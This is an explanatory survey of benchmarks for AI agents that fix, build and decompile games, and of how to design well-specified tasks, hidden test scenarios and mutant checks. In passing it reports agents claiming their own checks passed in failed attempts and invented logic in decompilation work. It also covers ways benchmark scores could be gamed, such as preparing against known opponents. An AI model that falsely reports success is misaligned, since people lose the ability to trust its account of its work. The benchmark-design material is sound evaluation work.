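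Two kinds of test, both from SWE-bench, grade the repairs. A fail-to-pass test covers behaviour that a bug has broken, so it fails at first and must pass after the repair. A pass-to-pass test covers behaviour that already works and must still work afterwards. A bug counts as fixed only if its fail-to-pass test and all the related pass-to-pass tests pass.

The pass-to-pass tests can change a model's score. In one level, the model Hy3 repaired the trigger for a cable car and passed the fail-to-pass test for that bug. But the repair also removed a condition that the original code had used, and the player could no longer move forward as required, so Hy3 earned no credit for the bug.

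To run a test, the software launches the game in a browser and replaces its clock with a virtual one that advances only in fixed steps. It sends an input, advances the clock, takes a snapshot of the game's state and checks a condition. A slow computer therefore doesn't give a falling player more time to land. The software resets the game before every test.

With so many bugs in one level, one may hide another. Suppose that one bug stops enemies from appearing and another doubles the damage they do. A test that the player never loses more than one heart would pass, but only because there is nothing to hit the player. *GameXpert-Bench* admits a bug only under these conditions:

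- Its fail-to-pass test passes on the clean game.
- That test fails when the bug is the only one present.
- It also fails when all the bugs are present.
- The related pass-to-pass tests pass on the clean game and on the game with all the bugs.

The pass-to-pass tests must also give the same result in five runs in a row. If a pass-to-pass test fails after a repair, the agent, rather than a remaining bug, caused the failure.

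In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the 17 models. Averaged over three runs, it fixed every bug in 22.3 of the 100 tasks and at least 90% of the bugs in 68.3 of them. Its headline score of 39.0 is the average of eleven percentages: the share of tasks in which it fixed at least 90% of the bugs, at least 91%, and so on up to 100%. This scoring is deliberately harsh. A model that misses one bug in a level with 20 has fixed 95% of them, which meets only six of the eleven thresholds.

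There are 100 tasks because each level appears in two versions. The first lists all the bugs. The second lists only problems of presentation and taste, and leaves the agent to find the rest, such as reversed controls. This split makes sense because an agent can discover that the left key moves the player right, but can't deduce which colour the artist wanted. With most of the bugs unlisted, Opus 5 scored 7.6 points lower and Hy3 scored 32.8 points lower.

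The fall reflects both whether the models detected bugs and how they responded to them. Claude Opus 4.8 found some of the hidden bugs but explained them as intentional design. GLM 5.2 noticed that a whole group of enemies was inactive but left it alone because fixing it went beyond "minimal changes". Some clients would want an agent to show that restraint.

Shen and colleagues apply the same two kinds of test to add-ons for existing games. Their 150 tasks cover 12 released games, including *Minecraft* and *Stardew Valley*. The agent can edit and test its code but has no access to the game. The benchmark then loads the add-on into the real game, along with any other add-ons it needs, and tests how it handles events such as a player's death or a server restart.

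Claude Opus 5.5 solved 69.0% of these tasks in November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved 61.0%. Opus 5.5 did better at repairs (75.0%) than at writing new add-ons (56.0%). Across the seven models, agents reported that their own checks had passed in at least 31% of the unsuccessful attempts. For example, in one task, a *Stardew Valley* add-on fails to report some of its machines, and a second add-on calls an existing function to display those reports. An agent could write a new function that returns the right data and passes the agent's own test, but the second add-on would never call it.

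### What a condition leaves out

A repair seldom has to restore the exact original value. If gravity was 980 before the bug, 950 may be just as good. The tests in *GameXpert-Bench* therefore accept a range, such as any value above 0 and up to 1,000, or require only that a speed has the right sign. These tests allow different repairs, but they can also pass a car that moves in the right direction and is unpleasant to drive. A narrower range would catch more bad handling but also reject more handling that players would like. Players differ in what they enjoy, so no range can be right for everyone.

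Conditions also cover only what somebody thought to check. The spike test won't detect that the player can walk through the far wall, that the music stops after a minute, or that the spikes are the same colour as the floor. For some of these faults, the condition to add is obvious once a player complains. A program could compare the colours of the spikes and the floor, but high contrast doesn't guarantee that a player in a hurry will recognise a spike as dangerous.

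The generation track of *GameXpert-Bench* leaves visual quality and player experience for people to judge. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) excludes any mechanic whose correctness depends on either. A benchmark with this exclusion can measure the remaining mechanics precisely, but a high score on it is weak evidence that an agent can make an attractive game.

### Do required labels restrict the agent?

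The labels in *SWE-Game* restrict an agent less than the fixed node names in some *GameDevBench* tasks do. An agent can build a hazard in any way, give it any name and attach it anywhere, as long as it adds the hazard to the right group, which takes one line of code.

The vocabulary suits some games better than others. Its standard groups are players, enemies, hazards, collectibles, checkpoints, doors, goals and interactive objects, which describe a platform game well. Only the player is required, but in a rhythm game with four lanes of falling notes, it isn't obvious what the player object should be. The standard controls are four directions, jump, action, pause and reset, though a game can declare more. An agent that is free to choose what game to make might choose one that fits this vocabulary, especially since it can see that the standard measurements are health, progress, time and score.

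Labels can also help the agent. A list of required roles is a reminder to include a goal, a way to lose and a restart. In one type of task, Chen and colleagues supply a skeleton project that already has the controls and labels, so the agent has a working example to build on.

Wrong labels can cause a check to reject working features or miss broken ones. If an agent builds a working spike but forgets to label it, the check finds no hazard. If it labels nine working spikes and leaves out a broken one, a check that looks only at labelled hazards will miss the fault. An agent could also declare a variable called health that falls on contact while the player carries on unharmed. The rules for Unity games in *SWE-Game* address this by requiring declared values to follow from what happens in play.

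A researcher could test whether labels make the games better or worse by giving agents the same briefs with and without the labelling rules and asking players to compare the results, without telling them which was which. Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for another part of their instructions, the reference video. With the video, the overall visual scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna rose by 2.2 and 5.6 points, but their scores for the composition of the game's content fell by 9.9 and 6.0.

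## Tasks scored by a contest, a simulated player or a match with an original

The checks in *SWE-Game* depend on labels because every agent writes a different game. A benchmark can avoid this by asking each model to write a program that plays the same existing game. It can then score the programs by which one wins under the game's rules.

### An hour to write a StarCraft bot

StarCraft bots, programs that play the strategy game without human help, have competed against each other since 2010, according to Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*. In September, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) set language models the task of writing such bots. Each model has one hour to write a bot in C++ for the Protoss, one of the game's three sides. It can compile its code, play batches of practice games and read summaries of each game's fights, construction and economy.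 When the hour is up, the harness takes whatever code is there.

Ten models each wrote five bots. These 50 bots played against one another and against nine human-written bots and three simple demo bots. Every pair played six games, two on each of three maps, for 366 games per bot and 11,346 in total. A side loses when it has no buildings left.

The results give each bot a rating on the Elo scale. For a model whose five bots have an average rating *R*, let *G*(*R*) be the average chance of beating the twelve demo and human-written bots. Then

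score = 100 × (*G*(*R*) − *G*(weakest)) / (*G*(strongest) − *G*(weakest))

The weakest demo bot, Four Gate Dragoon, therefore scores 0, and the best human-written bot, Stardust, scores 100. A model whose bots were better than Stardust would score above 100. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place among the models, and only GPT-6 Sol was close to them. All ten models used the same harness, so differences between harnesses can't explain the gaps.

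McPheeters averages the results of all five bots instead of taking the best, which matters because one model's attempts can vary widely. In LLM Skirmish (2026), a similar contest held in February, the win rates of Grok 4.1 Fast's scripts ranged from 6.5% to 75%. GPT-5.2 wrote one script that would have beaten the rest of the field 89% of the time, and another, with 39 helper functions, that ranked in the bottom tenth.

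### The score depends on the opponents

StarSkirmish scores the weakest reference bot 0 and the strongest 100, but a score between them also depends on the other reference bots. Suppose there were only three, rated 1000, 1400 and 1800, and a model's bots averaged 1600. They would beat the three about 97%, 76% and 24% of the time, so *G* would be 0.656. *G* would be 0.200 for the weakest reference bot and 0.800 for the strongest, so the model would score 76. If a bot rated 1700 replaced the one rated 1400, the model's score would fall to 65 even though its own bots hadn't changed.

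The choice of opponents can also decide who wins. *AIIDE 2023*, an analysis of that year's StarCraft contest at an academic conference, ranks BananaBrain first, with wins in 84.54% of its games, and Stardust second, with 83.43%, even though Stardust won 52% of the games between them. BananaBrain did better against most of the weaker bots, but Stardust won 95% of its games against McRave, compared with BananaBrain's 86%. Two more opponents like McRave would have put Stardust first, by about 86% to 85%.

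The 2026 MicroRTS LLM Competition scores each entry from 0 to 100 against a fixed set of six reference programs on two map sizes. This makes scores from different months comparable, but the scale will stop separating the best models once several of them beat all six programs.

A model can also prepare for known opponents. In StarSkirmish, the practice set and the reference set each contain three demo bots and nine human-written ones. The practice set includes Stardust. If the two sets are the same, as seems likely, a model can spend its hour learning to beat the bots that determine its score, and its bot might do worse against an unfamiliar opponent.

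### What contests find that unit tests miss

*ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on nine games, including Sudoku, Connect Four, Snake and poker. Each model writes a player for each game and has up to three chances to repair it if it fails the unit tests. Players that pass enter a tournament. The whole process runs five times per game, with new players each time. The TrueSkill rating system estimates each player's skill *μ* and the uncertainty *σ* of that estimate. It ranks players by *μ* − 3*σ*, a cautious estimate of their skill.

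All the players from DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet qualified for their tournaments, so a pass-or-fail grade would have given the two models the same score. But DeepSeek's players won 35.9% of their matches, compared with 21.0% for Claude's.

In Sudoku, the models' ranks depended on how fast their solvers ran. GPT-4.1 wrote a solver that used advanced rules to choose which cell to fill next, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote one that used simple trial and error. The advanced solver should have been faster in theory, but its extra bookkeeping made it nearly 28 times slower in Python. DeepSeek-R1's average rank was 1.4, compared with 14.8 for GPT-4.1. A timed unit test could also have found this difference in speed.

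Peng and colleagues conclude that unit tests barely predict success in the tournaments. They report a rank correlation of only 0.23 between the share of tests that a model's first attempt passes and its competitive ranking. The correlation calculated from their published averages is higher, at about 0.45 with overall win rate and 0.62 with average rank across the nine games. They also describe o3-mini, which had the best test results, as mid-tier in the tournaments, but it comes second on both of these measures. The 0.23 may come from comparing individual games or runs. In the averages, test and tournament results agree moderately well, with some large exceptions such as DeepSeek-R1, which had weak test results and the highest win rate.

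*ProxyWar* gives each player one match day, whereas *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) lets models revise their programs between matches. Eight models from 2025 played 1,680 one-on-one tournaments of 15 rounds each across six games. In each round, a model has up to 30 turns to edit its code before the programs compete. The benchmark then copies the match logs into each model's project. The model has no other information about earlier rounds except any notes it left in its files.

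This design shows how models respond to evidence about their own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overall winner, tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 did so in about a fifth. In almost 80% of rounds, nothing o3 had read or tested justified its edits, yet it finished third. GPT-5 made these assessments, and people checked a sample of 100. Sonnet 4.5 also left behind more than 30 new files in an average tournament, about 18 of which it never used after the round in which it created them. Such files make code harder to maintain, but they don't count against a model in a match.

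Yang and colleagues argue that models recover badly from defeat. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those straight after a loss. Some of that drop would occur even if the model adapted well, because it loses more often to strong opponents and plays the next round against the same opponent. A model that won 95% of its rounds against half its opponents and 47% against the other half would also win 71% overall, but only 51% after a loss.

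Sonnet 4.5 ranked first overall in *CodeClash*, though only fourth in poker. It didn't win a single round against a bot written by a human expert, which is a good reason to include human-written bots, as StarSkirmish does.

Contests can also work outside games, and *SWE-Duel* (2026) stages them in 15 real code repositories. Writing a strong StarCraft bot, however, is a different job from designing a good game. StarCraft's designers settled its rules, units and artwork in the 1990s, and the model adds no screens or controls. McPheeters reports that StarSkirmish scores correlate strongly with scores on four public coding benchmarks, which supports using StarSkirmish to measure programming ability. But a model could do well on all five tests and still design dull games.

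### Automatic players as measuring instruments

Automatic players can help to grade a new game, too. If a game rewards skill, a strong player should do clearly better in it than a weak one. A simple measure is

separation = strong player's win rate − weak player's win rate

Suppose that one program plans several moves ahead and another presses keys at random. Each plays 100 rounds of four games:

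| Game | Planner wins | Random player wins | Separation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 15 | 77 points | Planning helps |
| B | 51 | 49 | 2 points | Chance decides |
| C | 100 | 98 | 2 points | Almost any input wins |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 points | The game is too hard or impossible |

For game A, the 95% interval for the separation runs from about 68 to 86 points, so 100 rounds are plenty. For game B, it runs from −12 to 16.

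A large separation can still come from a bad game. If a game has a spot that no enemy can reach, the planner may find it and win every round while the random player keeps dying. A timed quiz on long multiplication would separate players well, but few people would play it for pleasure. Children enjoy Snakes and Ladders even though it involves no skill and so can't separate players. Separation is therefore at most necessary for quality, and only in games meant to reward skill. It also depends on the players chosen, since a planner that can't bluff might make a good bluffing game look like pure luck.

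*The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues, 2025) uses automatic players in this way. It has 12 problems in which a program generates levels, buildings, rules or other parts of a game. One problem, Arcade Rules, builds on *An Experiment in Automatic Game Design*, a 2008 paper by Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The program sets how objects move, what happens when they collide and how the player wins. The criteria require, among other things, that a player can win and can lose, and that different automatic players, such as one that stands still and one that acts at random, perform differently.

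These criteria were easy to meet. One generator drew 100 sets of rules at random in each of 200 generations and kept the best 100 overall. All 100 met every criterion, so at least one in about 200 random draws passed, which makes passing weak evidence of good design.

### Quality, diversity and control

Across the 12 problems, Khalifa and colleagues score a whole batch of generated content in three ways. They illustrate the measures with mazes:

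| Measure | What it counts | Requirement for a maze |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The share of items that meet the problem's basic requirements | The solution takes at least 20 steps |
| Diversity | The share that differ enough from the others | The solutions differ by at least five actions |
| Controllability | The share that match a value the user requested | The solution takes exactly the requested number of steps |

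Every item also gets a value from 0 to 1 on each measure and passes only if that value reaches 1. On a proportional scale, a maze with a 15-step solution would get 0.75 for quality. The maze would fail, but a generator could use the value to improve its next attempt.

A generator scored only on quality could do well by repeating one good level. In a test on the block-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, a hand-written script produced more solvable levels than the other methods, but most of those levels were not unique. Of the two language models in the same test, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, Llama produced more valid levels in two of the three games but was also more likely to copy examples from its prompt. The diversity measure compares the generated levels only with one another, so a model could pass it by copying several different examples.

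These measures can reject a level that has no solution or a batch of near-identical levels, but they can't show that a level is fun. A 20-step maze, for example, may be a single winding corridor in which the player never chooses a direction. In the *Super Mario Bros.* problem, a search algorithm tests whether a level is playable, and it may make jumps that most people would miss. Khalifa and colleagues say that a generator that solves one of their problems is good for "a specific hypothetical player".

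### Rebuilding a game byte for byte

Even with automatic players, someone has to decide how long a maze should be or how much skill should matter. When the task is to rebuild an existing game, the original determines these choices. In 2026 hobbyists used coding agents to recover readable source code from finished commercial games, a process called decompilation. In matching decompilation, the strictest form, the recovered code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this suits agents well because they can run the comparison repeatedly for hours without a person to grade the results.

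A typical loop, like the one in gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, works on one function at a time:

1. A tool collects the function's machine code and the definitions it needs.
2. An agent or a conventional decompiler writes C code for it.
3. A compiler turns the C code back into machine code.
4. A comparison tool looks for differences from the original.
5. If there are any, the agent tries again.

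A match usually requires the same compiler and settings that the original developers used, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of decomp.me, a site where volunteers work on such functions together. Even then, correct code can fail to match. For example, if the original adds up ten numbers from first to last and the new version adds them from last to first, the totals are the same but the instructions may differ.

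Maurice Heumann's team learned how much this check matters when it rebuilt an old first-person shooter (Heumann 2026, *500+ Billion Tokens Later*). In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it, and they covered about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game launched, showed its main menu and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read. But much of the code was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, removed other logic and replaced simple memory lookups with far slower ones.

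The reviewing agent had the original game to compare with, but the team had never defined what counted as correct. The team had also asked for modern, portable code, so some differences from the original were intentional. When a coding agent justified a change in a comment, the reviewer tended to believe it without checking. Heumann concluded that the team needed an automatic pass-or-fail check for each function. The team also postponed the modernisation, which makes sense because a version with its bugs fixed can no longer match the original.

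Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009, and reports that 83% of its functions now match byte for byte. That figure isn't comparable with the 51% in gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, about a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, because the 51% is a share of bytes of code, not functions. If a game has nine functions of 100 bytes and one of 1,100, matching the nine short ones completes 90% of the functions but only 45% of the bytes. The percentages also don't show how much of the work the agents did. TechSpot points out that many of the year's successes involved finishing projects that volunteers had already worked on for five or six years.

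Progress percentages can become a goal in themselves. The site decomp.dev had displayed them to keep volunteers motivated. It announced its closure on 15 October 2026, and its administrator complained that AI had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Even with a perfect match, the style of the source code remains a matter of taste. Willison quotes a hobbyist who wants Nintendo 64 code to look like something a developer of that era might have written.

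### The same behaviour from different code

Comparing bytes doesn't work when the new version runs on a different kind of machine. In *From 8086 to AI*, Astbury (2026) used GitHub Copilot to recreate the shooting game *Xenon 2* in JavaScript from its 123,496-byte MS-DOS program of 1993. The two versions can share hardly any code, so it makes more sense to compare how they behave.

One way to test this is to give both versions the same inputs and compare them after every tick. If *s*ₜ is the state of the original after tick *t* and *r*ₜ is the state of the new version, then for every *t*

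distance(*s*ₜ, *r*ₜ) ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the largest difference the evaluator will accept. Someone has to choose *ε* and decide which parts of the state count. If the ship is one pixel out of place, most players won't notice, but if that pixel decides whether a bullet hits, the two games will soon look quite different. Random events need the same seed in both versions, or enemies may appear in different places even though the rules are identical.

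*SWE-Game* uses its finished reference games more loosely, to define correct behaviour for games that may have different levels. *RevengeBench* (2026) applies the idea to bots. A model watches a bot and tries to reconstruct its strategy, and the benchmark measures how far the reconstructed bot's behaviour is from the original's. In the tank game RoboCode, the original bots are in Java and the reconstructions in Python.

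Behavioural tests allow more freedom than byte comparisons but prove less. Two identical programs on the same machine will respond identically to any input, whereas a behavioural test covers only the inputs somebody tried. If a player can hold any combination of four keys, there are 16 possible inputs per tick. At 60 ticks per second, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to play the first two seconds. A reconstruction could pass tests on thousands of recorded games and still go wrong when the player pauses during an explosion.

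Both kinds of comparison remove most arguments about taste, because the original fixes the height of a jump, the colour of the spikes and the number of enemies. They also remove most of the design work. Someone rebuilding *Xenon 2*, for example, doesn't have to decide whether a space shooter needs a shop. A model gets full marks for copying a tedious game perfectly and loses marks if it makes the game more fun.

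## How to write a task with a clear outcome

Someone who asks for a new game has to supply a standard for judging it, whereas StarCraft already has rules for who wins, and a remake of *Xenon 2* can be compared with the original. "Make a fun space game" gives no standard, and *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) advises rejecting such tasks. The guide draws on Terminal-Bench, a set of hard command-line tasks for agents, and gives "make this game more fun" as an example of a task to reject. Willison asked Claude Opus 5.5 for almost exactly that and liked the result, so the rule does exclude useful work.

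Bercovich suggests imagining two experts who read the task and each write a program to check the result. If the task is well specified, any build that passes one program will also pass the other. If the task is just to make a fun space game, one program might count explosions and the other might time how long people play, so a build could pass one and fail the other. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has a similar test: two experts should independently reach the same verdict.

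A space game can meet this standard if the task requires less. The following steps use an invented example that nobody has run.

### Choose behaviour that has a right answer

Che and colleagues built *GameLogicBench*, a September 2026 set of 72 tasks in the Godot engine, around mechanics with exact outcomes. They kept a mechanic only if its correctness depended on a unique value, a legal order of events or a quantity that the game must conserve, and they dropped any whose correctness depended on how it looked or felt. Screeners also had to write the test for each idea in one sentence, and they dropped the idea if they couldn't.

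Their standards discourage limits such as "no more than three enemies get through", because the result depends on the player's skill as well as on how the game works, and a failure doesn't show which rule broke. "The player survives for a minute" would be a poor requirement for the space game for the same reason.

Enemy combat is a better choice because the enemy ships barely fought back in the programmer's attempts to reproduce OpenAI's gallery game, and a program can check when an enemy fires and where it aims. The illustration also gives the player a supply of energy, which drops when the player shoots or gets hit.

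A game mechanic like gliding usually needs several requirements. *CraftBench-UE* (Wu, Calderone and Tsen, 2026), a set of 70 tasks for Unreal Engine, describes a gliding ability that must slow a character's fall, use up a resource called Power, and end when the Power runs out. In seven failed submissions, the ability switched on but did not produce the required glide. Six of the seven still used Power, so a test of Power alone could have accepted most of them.

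### State the rules and leave the rest open

The space game has these rules:

| Rule | Kind of correctness | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| The ship starts with 100 energy. A cell adds 25, up to a maximum of 100. A hit costs 20 and a shot costs 5. Within a tick, cells count first, then hits, then shots. | Conserved quantity | None |
| A hit destroys a ship that has less than 20 energy. A ship with less than 5 can't fire. | Unique value | None |
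| An enemy shows a warning light for 0.5 seconds before every shot. | Legal order | One tick either way |
| The shot flies towards the point where the player's ship was when the light came on. | Unique value | 2 degrees |
| While the game is paused, nothing moves and no timer runs. | Unique value | None |

At 60 ticks per second, the warning lasts 30 ticks. The tolerance of one tick is there because some programmers will count the tick in which the light comes on and others won't, and no player could see the difference.

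The tolerance for aim must be much smaller than the error it should catch. Suppose the player's ship is 300 units from an enemy and flies sideways at 200 units per second. It moves 100 units during the warning, so an enemy that wrongly aims at the ship's current position will be off by about 18 degrees. The error is only this large if the ship is fast enough, so the task also has to fix the ship's speed at 200.

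A tolerance can also be too strict. Anthropic describes a grader for the benchmark CORE-Bench that rejected 96.12 because the correct answer was listed as 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on that benchmark, then 95% after people corrected this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

The tests also need a way to control the game and read its state, so every build must provide four functions:

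```
load(scene)   place ships, shots and energy cells, set the energy,
              and hold chosen enemies still
keys(list)    hold these keys down
step(n)       advance the game by n ticks
state()       return positions, energy and a log of warnings,
              shots, hits and pickups
```

A build could report a correct energy total that has no effect on its gun, as with the declared health values in *SWE-Game*, so the tests must also check consequences. For example, pressing the fire key with 3 units left must not create a shot. *GameEngineBench* has less of this problem because its tests read the state that Unreal Engine itself holds.

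The task then lists what the agent may decide: the setting, artwork, sound, number of enemies, their flight paths and the layout of the levels. The list also reminds the author of the tests not to depend on any of these. A test that waited for an enemy to fly into range would depend on its flight path, so `load` can hold an enemy still.

A published brief from *GameLogicBench* shows how much detail a real task can need. The agent programs a guard to watch a platform. When an intruder is in plain view, the guard must promptly get within 130 units of it while standing on the ground, so leaping past the intruder doesn't count. During quiet periods, the guard must cover at least 34% of its home platform and spend no more than six seconds away from it. These requirements are limits, which the screening standards allow only in a supporting role, so the distinction between limits and exact rules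 is less clear in practice.

Bercovich recommends keeping the brief short, because each extra phrase may add an ambiguity or a detail that the tests don't check. Task writers can shorten it by describing how the finished program should behave and leaving out instructions on how to code it.

### Repair an ambiguous rule

The table doesn't yet say when an enemy starts its warning. A first draft might read:

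> Enemies shoot at the player when they get close.

Suppose the author's test puts a ship 420 units from an enemy and expects no shot, because the author had a range of 400 in mind. An agent can't know that number unless the draft states it. Even if the draft says "within 400 units", that could mean the distance between the ships' centres or between their hulls. If the player's ship has a radius of 15 and the enemy a radius of 20, ships whose centres are 420 units apart have hulls only 385 units apart. A build that measures between hulls will fire and fail the test, even though it followed the draft's wording.

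The draft also leaves open how often an enemy fires and what happens if the player escapes during the warning. A repaired version reads:

> An enemy starts a warning in the first tick when its centre is at most 400 units from the centre of the player's ship and, if it has fired before, at least two seconds have passed since its last shot. Thirty ticks later it fires once, even if the player has left its range. An enemy destroyed during the warning does not fire.

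The author could instead have kept "within 400 units" and moved the test ships. Under either way of measuring, an enemy should fire at 300 units and should not fire at 500. Bercovich describes the same choice between accepting every reasonable reading and tightening the instruction. Bercovich thinks tightening is usually easier because the checking program is the harder part to write. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends checking exactly what the task states and testing the checker on valid alternative solutions.

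Published benchmarks contain such ambiguities too. Anthropic reports that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found tasks that asked agents to reach a certain score when the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction lost marks. Two experts who independently reviewed the same 30 submissions to *GameEngineBench* agreed on 27, and all three disagreements came from ambiguity in the specification or uncertainty about how to interpret the behaviour.

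### Hide most of the scenarios

The agent needs one example to run while it works. In the space game's public example, an enemy sits 300 units from a motionless ship. It lights up, fires and hits, and the ship's energy falls from 100 to 80. A build can get this right and still break most of the rules, so the author writes six more scenarios and keeps them hidden:

| Hidden scenario | What varies | Correct result | Fault it should catch |
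|---|---|---|---|
| The ship flies sideways during the warning | Starting position | The shot goes to the earlier position | The enemy aims at the current position |
| The ship leaves the enemy's range during the warning | Starting distance, 360–385 | The enemy still fires | Leaving cancels the shot |
| The ship stays out of range for ten seconds | Distance, 415–500 | No warnings or shots | The enemy fires at any distance |
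| The player pauses during the warning | Length of the pause | The enemy fires after 30 unpaused ticks | The timer runs during the pause |
| The ship collects a cell | Energy, 80–95 | Energy becomes 100 | Energy has no maximum |
| A hit and a press of the fire key fall in the same tick | Energy, 20–24 | The ship survives and doesn't fire | The shot counts before the hit |

None of the distances is exactly 400, where a rounding error could decide the result. A seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, selects the values within each range. With four seeds per scenario, the author has 24 test cases.

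*GameLogicBench* works the same way on a larger scale. People designed the structure of its 403 scenarios, and seeds turn them into 1,451 test cases, or about 20 per task. Varying only the numbers would make a much weaker test, because a program that handles one arrangement correctly will usually handle slightly shifted copies too.

Che and colleagues give the agent the required behaviour, the interface, the names of the files it may deliver, and one scenario that it can run. They also tell it that the game's layout changes from one run to the next. They withhold the hidden scenarios, any hint about which situations will be harder, and the code that judges the result. They even rule out advice such as "don't hardcode", because it would give away part of the solution.

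In one task, the agent rebuilds the code that moves a character. The brief requires the character to climb low steps from any direction. In the public scenario, the character approaches a step from one side. A hidden scenario tests the same behaviour in a new situation, where the character approaches from the other side and a wall farther on is too high to climb.

Hidden scenarios could easily become unfair. Anthropic's guide says that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Che and colleagues also allow rules that the agent can discover in the project's existing code, which is realistic for someone joining an established project. The space game has no existing code, so every rule has to be in the brief. The brief should say that the positions of the ships vary, but it doesn't need to mention the pause during a warning, because the rule about pausing already covers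 it.

To find out how much the hidden scenarios matter, Che and colleagues regraded the submissions from all 20 combinations of model and harness on 36 of their tasks. With the full set of scenarios, 488 submissions failed. With only the public scenario, 418 of those passed, which raised the success rate from about 32% to 90% and would have made the benchmark look almost solved.

### Check every tick

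The hidden tests in *GameLogicBench* check its rules at every tick, using both the current state and the record of events. Checking only the ship's energy at the end of each run could overlook an enemy that fires without a warning and misses, because the final state may be exactly the same as in a correct game.

For the space game's energy, the condition at each tick *t* while the ship survives is

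*E*ₜ = min(100, *E*ₜ₋₁ + 25*c*ₜ) − 20*h*ₜ − 5*s*ₜ

where *E*ₜ is the energy after the tick, and *c*ₜ, *h*ₜ and *s*ₜ are the numbers of cells, hits and shots in it. If the ship has 22 energy when a hit and a press of the fire key coincide, the hit leaves it with 2 and the gun stays silent. A game that counted the shot first would leave 17, and the hit would then destroy the ship.

On the same 36 tasks, Che and colleagues kept all the scenarios but checked only the final state. Of the 488 failed submissions, 64 (about one in eight) then passed despite having broken a rule along the way, which raised the success rate by 8.9 percentage points. Final-state checks were still much better than a single public scenario.

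### Test the test

Before using any of this, the author needs to know that the tests accept good games and reject bad ones. Che and colleagues try each task on four kinds of program:

| Program | Required result | Space-game example |
|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | Pass every case, with room to spare | Each warning counts down from 30 |
| An equivalent solution with different code | Pass | Each warning stores the tick in which the enemy will fire |
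| A naive solution with common mistakes | Fail | The enemy aims at the current position and its timer ignores pauses |
| Mutants, each with one required capability removed | Fail | One version for each fault in the table of hidden scenarios |

The equivalent solution reveals tests that accept only the author's way of programming the game, and the mutants reveal gaps in the tests. All six of the space game's mutants pass the public example.

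*GameDevBench*, *CraftBench-UE* and *GameEngineBench* all require the unfinished starting project to fail. For a game made from scratch, the task's author could check that a blank page and a game with no enemies both fail.

Testing the checks in *GameLogicBench* only against correct solutions would have left many gaps. Before mutants were used to improve the checks on its 36 tasks, 127 of 666 mutants passed, revealing 24 missing checks across 19 tasks. Fixing these gaps had little effect on the results of real submissions. Across nine models in two harnesses, only three results changed from pass to fail, or about 0.5% if every model attempted every task in both harnesses. Agents had seldom made the mistakes that the original checks missed, but a later model might make them more often.

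Mutants made a larger difference in *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of proposed changes to large software systems. Its original tests caught 61% of 1,688 mutants, and tests added to close the gaps raised the share to 96%. The tests in *GameEngineBench* reject 550 of 567 mutants, or 97%, but its authors had already used the same mutants to find weak tests. The paper therefore treats 97% as an upper limit on the share of faults the tests would catch if the faults had not been planted.

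Even a large number of tests can miss faults if they are the wrong kind. In *GameEngineBench*, 493 submissions passed every test short of a full game session, and 209 of those then failed in a full session. The space game's author should also run a few cases with real key presses in a browser, in case the four functions work but the game's own controls don't.

A coding agent can draft the tests, as agents did for *GameLogicBench*, provided that somebody tries them on mutants, which are copies of the program with deliberate faults. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked agents to write tests for 165 applications from written specifications. Most of the tests were valid, but even the best agent's tests caught only just over half of the mutants. Many of the test suites were too small and missed the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a fault.

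A task can also be unfair in ways that its author can't see. Bercovich suggests temporarily adding hints to the instructions and re-examining the checking program if a well-guided agent still fails. Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. All 11 configurations in *GameEngineBench* failed the same 43 of its 110 tasks. Those tasks seem sound, though, because the reference solutions pass every test and the two experts upheld all 195 verdicts they reviewed.

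Many ideas fail these checks. Che and colleagues started with roughly 200, and 122 got through construction, calibration and a review by a separate agent. People then considered whether each of those was difficult enough and added something new, and accepted 72. Bercovich reports that some Terminal-Bench tasks took an author and a reviewer well over 40 hours.

In September 2026, Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did best on *GameLogicBench*, solving 38 of the 72 tasks (52.8%). It solved 62% of the tasks with one isolated mechanic, 54% of those with several interacting mechanics, and 43% of those set in an existing project. Qwen 3.8 Max came second with 44.4%. Three other sets of attempts were run three times each, and their scores had standard deviations of about four points, so luck may explain part of Claude's lead over Qwen.

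Across all 20 combinations of model and harness, the program ran but broke a rule in about 74% of the failed scenarios. The agents passed 89% of the scenarios that tested Godot's own clock and physics, but only 53% to 59% of those that tested timing, movement through space, or keeping to a decision over many ticks. The space game's warnings require these abilities, because each enemy must remember a target and keep track of time through a pause.

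### One build, three scores

Suppose a build of the space game gets everything right except the pause. It passes five of the six hidden scenarios with every seed, or 20 of the 24 cases. If *r*ᵢ is 1 when it passes case *i* and 0 when it fails, the strictest rule multiplies the results:

*S* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₂₄

One failure makes the score zero. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 benchmarks, calls this all-pass scoring. Partial credit averages the results instead, so 20 passes out of 24 give a score of 83%.

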